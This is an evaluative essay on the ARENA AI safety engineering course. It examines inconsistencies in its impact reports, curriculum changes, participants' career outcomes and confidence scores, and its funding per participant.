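Anyone comparing cohorts should check each figure against the report on the run it describes. ARENA's report on the sixth run gives two sets of starting scores. In the summary and the chapters on each subject, participants began at 3.7 in interpretability and 4.2 in evaluations. The section on selection instead gives 3.4 and 3.9, which are ARENA 5.0's scores, probably left over from the earlier text. Using these would overstate the gains in both subjects by 0.3 points. The report also describes 8.7 as the highest teaching score on record, although ARENA 5.0 had a higher score of 9.3, which the report itself cites soon afterwards.

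In its next report, ARENA gave the sixth run's enjoyment score as 8.7 instead of 8.9, which makes the seventh run's improvement look like a full point. The same report put applications for ARENA 5.0 at about 330, not 350. The eighth run's report has two figures for the final interpretability score, 6.3 and 6.4.

A discrepancy in the fourth run's figures matters more for judging ARENA 5.0. Staff gave the total self-study estimate as 10.2 weeks, but its four parts add up to 10.8. They may have counted the eight people who skipped fundamentals as needing no time for it, since that calculation gives 10.2. The later totals are plain sums. Calculated that way throughout, the estimate fell from 10.8 weeks in the fourth run to 9.3 in ARENA 5.0, a larger drop than the published figures suggest. It returned to 10.8 in the sixth run, which had the same structure as ARENA 5.0.

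### What became of the planned improvements

After ARENA 5.0, staff decided that small improvements to the London course were a poor use of limited resources. They wanted to do more for people studying the material elsewhere, while updating the curriculum for everyone.

Staff had wanted to teach how developers train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The sixth run included some of this, and by the eighth the course had a unit on reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the model's answer is right. The eighth run also introduced AI control, which covers ways to stop a model from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. Participants liked it and asked for more. Technical governance, which staff were also considering in 2025, is not on the topic lists for the eighth and ninth runs.

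McDougall also wrote a chapter on alignment science, with five sets of exercises on subjects such as how reasoning models reach their answers. ARENA added all this material without lengthening the course. Some of the new exercise sets took longer than a day, and several participants in the eighth run said they or others had got through only about half of the interpretability material.

The evaluations week has changed several times but still has the same weakness, which is that participants think they could cover it alone fairly quickly. Staff rebuilt the exercises on agents for the sixth run, using the Inspect library throughout, and added AI control for the eighth. Participants' estimate of how long the week would take them alone has stayed between 1.3 and 1.6 weeks. In the eighth run it was back at 1.3, the same as in ARENA 5.0, and only one of 26 participants chose evaluations as their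 favourite part of the course. Several people who criticised the week still wanted ARENA to keep it. The low estimate is a problem if the aim is to make five weeks in London as valuable as possible, but ARENA also wants to help people studying alone, who benefit from material they can manage without a teacher.

**Independent learners.** In 2026, ARENA moved its teaching materials to a new website that brings all the chapters together, at first without the planned progress trackers. In 2025, staff had also planned to record a lecture for each day and make walkthroughs of the main exercises, but neither appears in the next three impact reports. There is a Slack group for independent study. In *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program*, Zhang (2026), a software engineer who had studied some machine learning, rated self-study 9 out of 10 for usefulness and enjoyment, but said that the order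 of the sections was sometimes confusing and that studying alone could be isolating. In London, a lecture or a teaching assistant can make up for a confusing order, so the staff's finding that the order made little difference may not apply to people working alone.

TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, taught ARENA's material in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025, with ARENA's permission. Its participants met on Saturdays for 14 weeks, worked in pairs and had a remote teaching assistant. Covering the whole curriculum at that pace would have taken 25 weeks, so the organisers left out reinforcement learning, though several participants wished it had been included.

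Of the 21 people who started TARA, 19 finished. The organisers took a refundable deposit to discourage people from dropping out. They asked the 19 how likely they would have been to complete the curriculum alone, which ARENA's published surveys don't cover. The average answer was 41.8%, and nine put their chances at 30% or lower. These are guesses, and they come only from people who had just finished, but they fit what some ARENA participants said about needing the structure of a course.

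The Australian course, TARA, also shows what outside groups could use from ARENA. TARA changed partners every week, which sometimes paired people with very different skills, and some felt this held them back. ARENA's matching algorithm might help. TARA's organisers wanted clearer guidance on how long each exercise should take, and thought the least useful ones should be cut. In 2025, ARENA planned guidebooks for teaching assistants in other programmes, but its later impact reports don't mention them.

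ARENA scheduled its ninth run for 5 October to 6 November 2026, with broadly the same structure as the eighth. It had not published an impact report on that run by early December, but the report on ARENA 5.0 also took more than two months. The published topic list for the ninth run includes newer reinforcement-learning methods but not deep Q-learning. If staff have dropped deep Q-learning, they will also lose one of the few specific skill questions they have asked every cohort since ARENA 5.0.

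## Careers, community and cost

On the last day of ARENA 5.0, eight of the 28 participants told staff they had confirmed full-time positions in AI safety starting within four months, mostly as research scientists or doctoral students. Another 13 were applying for jobs in the field, and six planned to apply. These numbers are ARENA's main evidence for its fourth success criterion, speeding up participants' move into safety careers.

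Most of the eight, however, already had their job offers when they arrived. Hindmarch and Scriven say so in their summary, and explain that these people came largely because the material would help them do the jobs better. They leave this out of the careers section, where they present the eight positions as part of "the programme's impact", so a reader who skipped the summary would credit the course with all eight jobs.

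Most of the eight participants with confirmed positions had received their offers before the course began, so the course can't have caused those offers. The early offers show that ARENA chose people whom research groups and universities had also chosen. That is good evidence for the first criterion, finding high-quality participants, but very little for the fourth. At most three people could have received an offer during the course, and even they may have applied before April, since five weeks is short for a hiring process. Some of the eight may already have been alignment researchers, since ARENA's count of confirmed positions includes people continuing work they were already doing.

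The course may still have made these people better at their jobs. For example, a doctoral student who has already replicated a circuit in GPT-2 small probably needs less help in the first month. This benefit is separate from helping someone get a job, and measuring it would require asking the participants or their supervisors some months later.

Many of the 19 people who were applying or planning to apply would probably have given the same answer in April, because staff select partly for this intention. ARENA published no starting figure for comparison. In the eighth run, 18 of 26 respondents said their career goals had changed at least partly during the course, and four called the change significant. The answers don't show whether people moved towards safety work, away from it, or from one kind of safety work to another.

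### Jobs that began with the course

| Run | Participants | Confirmed full-time position | In a hiring process | Applying or planning to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 33 | 4 | not reported | 24 |
| 5.0 | 28 | 8 | not reported | 19 |
| 6.0 | 27 | 4 | at least 2 | 23 |
| 7.0 | 29 | none listed | 4 | 24 |
| 8.0 | 26 | 6 | 6 | 13 |

Some categories overlap. In the sixth run, for example, one person with a confirmed position was also applying or planning to apply elsewhere.

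The number of confirmed positions is a poor guide to how good a run of the course was, because it depends mainly on how many people with offers happen to apply. The seventh cohort gave the highest ratings for enjoyment and for how much the course had strengthened their position in the field, yet ARENA listed no confirmed full-time positions for it.

ARENA's report on the eighth run is much clearer about whether the course led to jobs. All six people with confirmed positions had them before the course. Six others were in hiring processes, two of which came about because the participants were at ARENA and LISA. ARENA calls these two cases "counterfactual placements", meaning jobs that people would not have got without the course. That goes too far, because the two participants were still in hiring processes, but the report is right to separate earlier offers from new openings.

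The sixth and seventh runs had similar cases. In the sixth, ARENA reported one part-time role that a participant had found through the course and at least two hiring processes that had started because of it. In the seventh, it reported one such process. With the two cases from the eighth, that makes at least six among 82 participants. If ARENA 5.0 was similar, about two of its 28 participants would have left with a job or a serious opening because of the course. This is a rough estimate, and it misses any opening that came later.

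### What happened later

Liza Tennant, the participant who also gave a guest talk on reinforcement learning, was a researcher at Google DeepMind by the next run, in September 2025. ARENA invited her back to speak that month, and she spoke again in the seventh and eighth runs. ARENA doesn't attribute the job to the course, and she already knew reinforcement learning well enough to lecture her own cohort on it.

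Participants in the sixth run could also talk one-to-one with people from ARENA 5.0 who were by then working in AI safety. ARENA did not say how many such people there were, and some may have been among the eight who already had positions.

In its advertisement for the fifth run, ARENA said that former participants had joined the research programmes MATS and LASR, taken engineering jobs at Apollo Research, Anthropic and METR, and founded new organisations. The advertisement for the sixth run has nearly the same list, with the UK's AI Security Institute in place of Anthropic. The lists show that people who took the course can get such jobs, but without totals, dates or cohorts they don't show how often this happens. The second advertisement also appeared only about a week after ARENA 5.0 ended, too early to include much about that cohort.

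ARENA has not published a follow-up of the whole 2025 cohort, although the people who were applying in May 2025 have now had 18 months to find work. MATS, which pairs participants with experienced research mentors, has surveyed its former participants. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 8% said the programme had not contributed to their job progression, while 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could recognise. Asked about their publications, 78% said these would possibly or probably not have happened without MATS. Former participants can overrate a programme they liked, and "possibly" could mean anything from a slight chance to a substantial one. But they were answering about actual jobs and papers, which participants surveyed on the last day of a programme cannot yet do.

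ARENA could go further than MATS at little expense, because it has a natural comparison group. Some people passed selection but could not attend: five for ARENA 5.0, nine for the seventh run and eight for the eighth. A few may have attended a later run. The others met the same standard as the participants but missed the course, often for reasons such as visas that had little to do with their ability. If most of them now work in safety too, the course probably made less difference than its participants' careers suggest. The group is small, and visa problems can also make it harder to find a job, so applicants who narrowly failed the interview would be a useful second comparison.

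### Confidence in the field

Before and after the course, staff asked participants how confident they were that AI safety was the right field for them. The next table shows the average answers out of 10, along with participants' ratings of how valuable it was to be at LISA and how much the course had strengthened their position to work in technical AI safety.

| Run | Right field: before | Right field: after | Rise | Value of LISA | Stronger position |
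|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 7.7 | 8.2 | 0.5 | 8.9 | not reported |
| 5.0 | 7.9 | 8.4 | 0.5 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| 6.0 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| 7.0 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 0.4 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| 8.0 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 9.4 | 8.6 |

The half-point rise in ARENA 5.0 is small and typical. People who give up five weeks without pay for a course on AI safety are already fairly sure about the field, so their scores have little room to rise. The eighth run is the exception, as its participants gained half of the points available to them, compared with about a quarter in ARENA 5.0. Many of them were academics hoping to move into AI safety from other subjects. This fits the idea that such a course changes the minds of newcomers more than those of people already in the field, though one cohort can't establish it.

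Participants answered about "AI safety", but in its summary, ARENA describes the result as confidence that *technical* AI safety is right for them. Someone who found the coding tedious and decided to work on policy instead could have given a 10.

A rise in average confidence isn't necessarily the best result. If the course lets people test whether the work suits them, it should put some of them off, and it is better for them to find out in five weeks than two years into a job. In the fourth run, two of the 33 became less confident, which ARENA's staff welcomed as a sign that the material was demanding enough to be a real test. Only the average is available for ARENA 5.0, so a few people may have changed their minds without it showing.

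### The office and the people in it

The 9.6 for LISA was ARENA's highest score for the office at the time, up from 8.9 in the fourth run. It is the main numerical evidence for the third criterion, integrating participants into the AI safety community, but it is hard to interpret as a measure of integration because ARENA also words the question as how far being at the LISA offices in person "contributed positively" to the experience. Someone could answer 10 because of the free lunches, the teaching assistants or the lack of distractions without having met anyone outside the course.

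The comments are better evidence of contact with the field. One participant took many opportunities to talk to people who worked at LISA but were not on the course. Another said that working with researchers of different styles and backgrounds had given them plenty of answers for job interviews. A third had gained "a bit more research taste" from discussing which research directions were worth pursuing. Staff chose which comments to print, so it is unclear how many others had similar experiences.

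The score is also too close to the top of the scale to tell one good run from another. In the seventh run, 26 of 29 people gave LISA a 10 and the other three gave it a 9. The most informative result may be the fall to 9.4 in the eighth run, when several participants had trouble concentrating because the office was crowded and noisy. The building is useful to ARENA because many safety researchers work there, but it is now sometimes too crowded. A better test of integration would be to ask participants six months later which people they had met at LISA they were still in touch with, especially participants who had gone home to Australia or the Philippines.

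### The most valuable gain

Staff sorted the 23 answers about the most valuable gain by theme. One answer could count under several themes, and there were 40 mentions in all:

| Theme | Answers |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning skills and knowledge | 13 |
| Meeting talented and like-minded people | 9 |
| Being able to teach themselves in future | 7 |
| Confidence to take on technical safety work | 6 |
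| Carrying out a project quickly | 4 |
| An impressive capstone project | 1 |

ARENA concludes that 96% of answers named either technical skills or relationships. It got this figure by adding the 13 people who mentioned skills to the 9 who mentioned relationships and dividing by 23. That is correct only if nobody mentioned both, but the staff's method allows answers that do. If all nine people who mentioned relationships also mentioned skills, the true figure would be 13 out of 23, or 57%.

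At least some participants mentioned both skills and relationships. One most valued "experience doing ML coding" and connections with others on the course. Another answer, which staff list as an example of meeting people, also mentions improving skills in areas of AI safety where the participant had lacked experience. If both answers counted under both themes, the total would fall to 20 out of 23, or 87%. That would still be a large majority, so the error doesn't change the overall finding. From the sixth run onwards, ARENA has divided by the number of mentions instead, which avoids the double counting. On that basis, skills and relationships made up 22 of the 40 mentions in ARENA 5.0, or 55%.

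In the fourth run, the most common answer was meeting people. It was skills in ARENA 5.0, meeting people again in the sixth run, and skills in the seventh and eighth. These changes probably mean little, because there were so few answers and staff decided how to sort them.

One 2025 participant reasoned that the most valuable part of the course had to be the connections and discussions, because the material is free online and they could have worked through it alone, though with much more effort. Many more people named skills, but a cheaper version of the course could also teach those. The benefits that only London offers therefore deserve extra weight in deciding whether to pay for flights and five weeks of housing there.

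### What it costs

The ARENA 5.0 impact report includes no cost figures, although readers had asked for them after the previous run. One commented on the ARENA 4.0 report that it was impossible to compare the course with other programmes without knowing how much it cost. The reader also disputed the staff's description of ARENA as a "comparatively low-cost way" for people to find out whether the work suits them, arguing that five weeks with all expenses paid is a lot compared with a hackathon, such as those run by the research group Apart.

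ARENA's staff replied that they were confident the course was among the most cost-effective of its kind, but they gave no figure. They said they selected very able people and paid for travel and accommodation but not stipends. They also cited the four participants with safety jobs and the 24 who were applying or planning to. They added that hackathons are useful for a first look at the field, while ARENA offers four weeks of thorough training and a week-long project.

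ARENA saves money by not paying stipends. LASR Labs, in the same office, offered participants £11,000 for living expenses over 13 weeks in 2026, or about £4,200 per five weeks. ARENA saves less than that because it pays for housing directly. Its participants also bear part of the cost by going without five weeks' pay. LASR's participants produce research papers during their programme, so a lower cost per person doesn't make ARENA better value.

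The other arguments are weaker. The course selects very able people, who are more likely to do good safety work but also more likely to have done it anyway. The staff's report cited the two people who became less confident as evidence that the course was a real test of fit, but their reply cited the same two as evidence that it put few people off. Both claims may be true, but if a high number and a low number would each have counted in the course's favour, the number is not evidence for either claim.

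A second reader then found a public grant of £245,895 and asked whether that was the budget for the run. They also asked how four people had completed full hiring processes in about four weeks. For ARENA 5.0, at least, most had done so beforehand.

The grant came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) dates it to July 2024, shortly before the fourth run. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) first listed the next award, made in January 2025, as £817,200. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) gives the final amount, after an update that May, as £845,790, or about $1.04 million.

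None of these records specifies which runs the money was for or how ARENA was to spend it, so the cost of ARENA 5.0 can't be calculated from them. ARENA's report on the seventh run refers to "our 2025 grant period", which suggests that the second grant supported the fifth, sixth and seventh runs. If so, it comes to about £10,100 for each of their 84 participants. The 2024 grant comes to about £7,500 per participant, assuming it was for the fourth run alone.

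These figures show funding per participant, which may differ a good deal from the cost of the course. Other donors may have contributed, and some of the money may have paid for the free online materials or salaries between runs. The increase from £7,500 to £10,100 could be due to better housing, more work for people studying elsewhere, or a grant that covered more months of staff time.

Even with an exact cost, judging ARENA 5.0's value for money would require better evidence about its effect on careers. At £10,100 each, the 28 participants cost about £280,000 in total. If the course brought one person into safety work who would otherwise have done something else, it cost about £280,000 per additional researcher or engineer. If it brought in five, it cost about £56,000 each. Neither calculation includes the benefit to people who were already going into the field and became better at their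 jobs, or to those who learned from ARENA's material without coming to London, such as the 19 who finished TARA's course in Australia.
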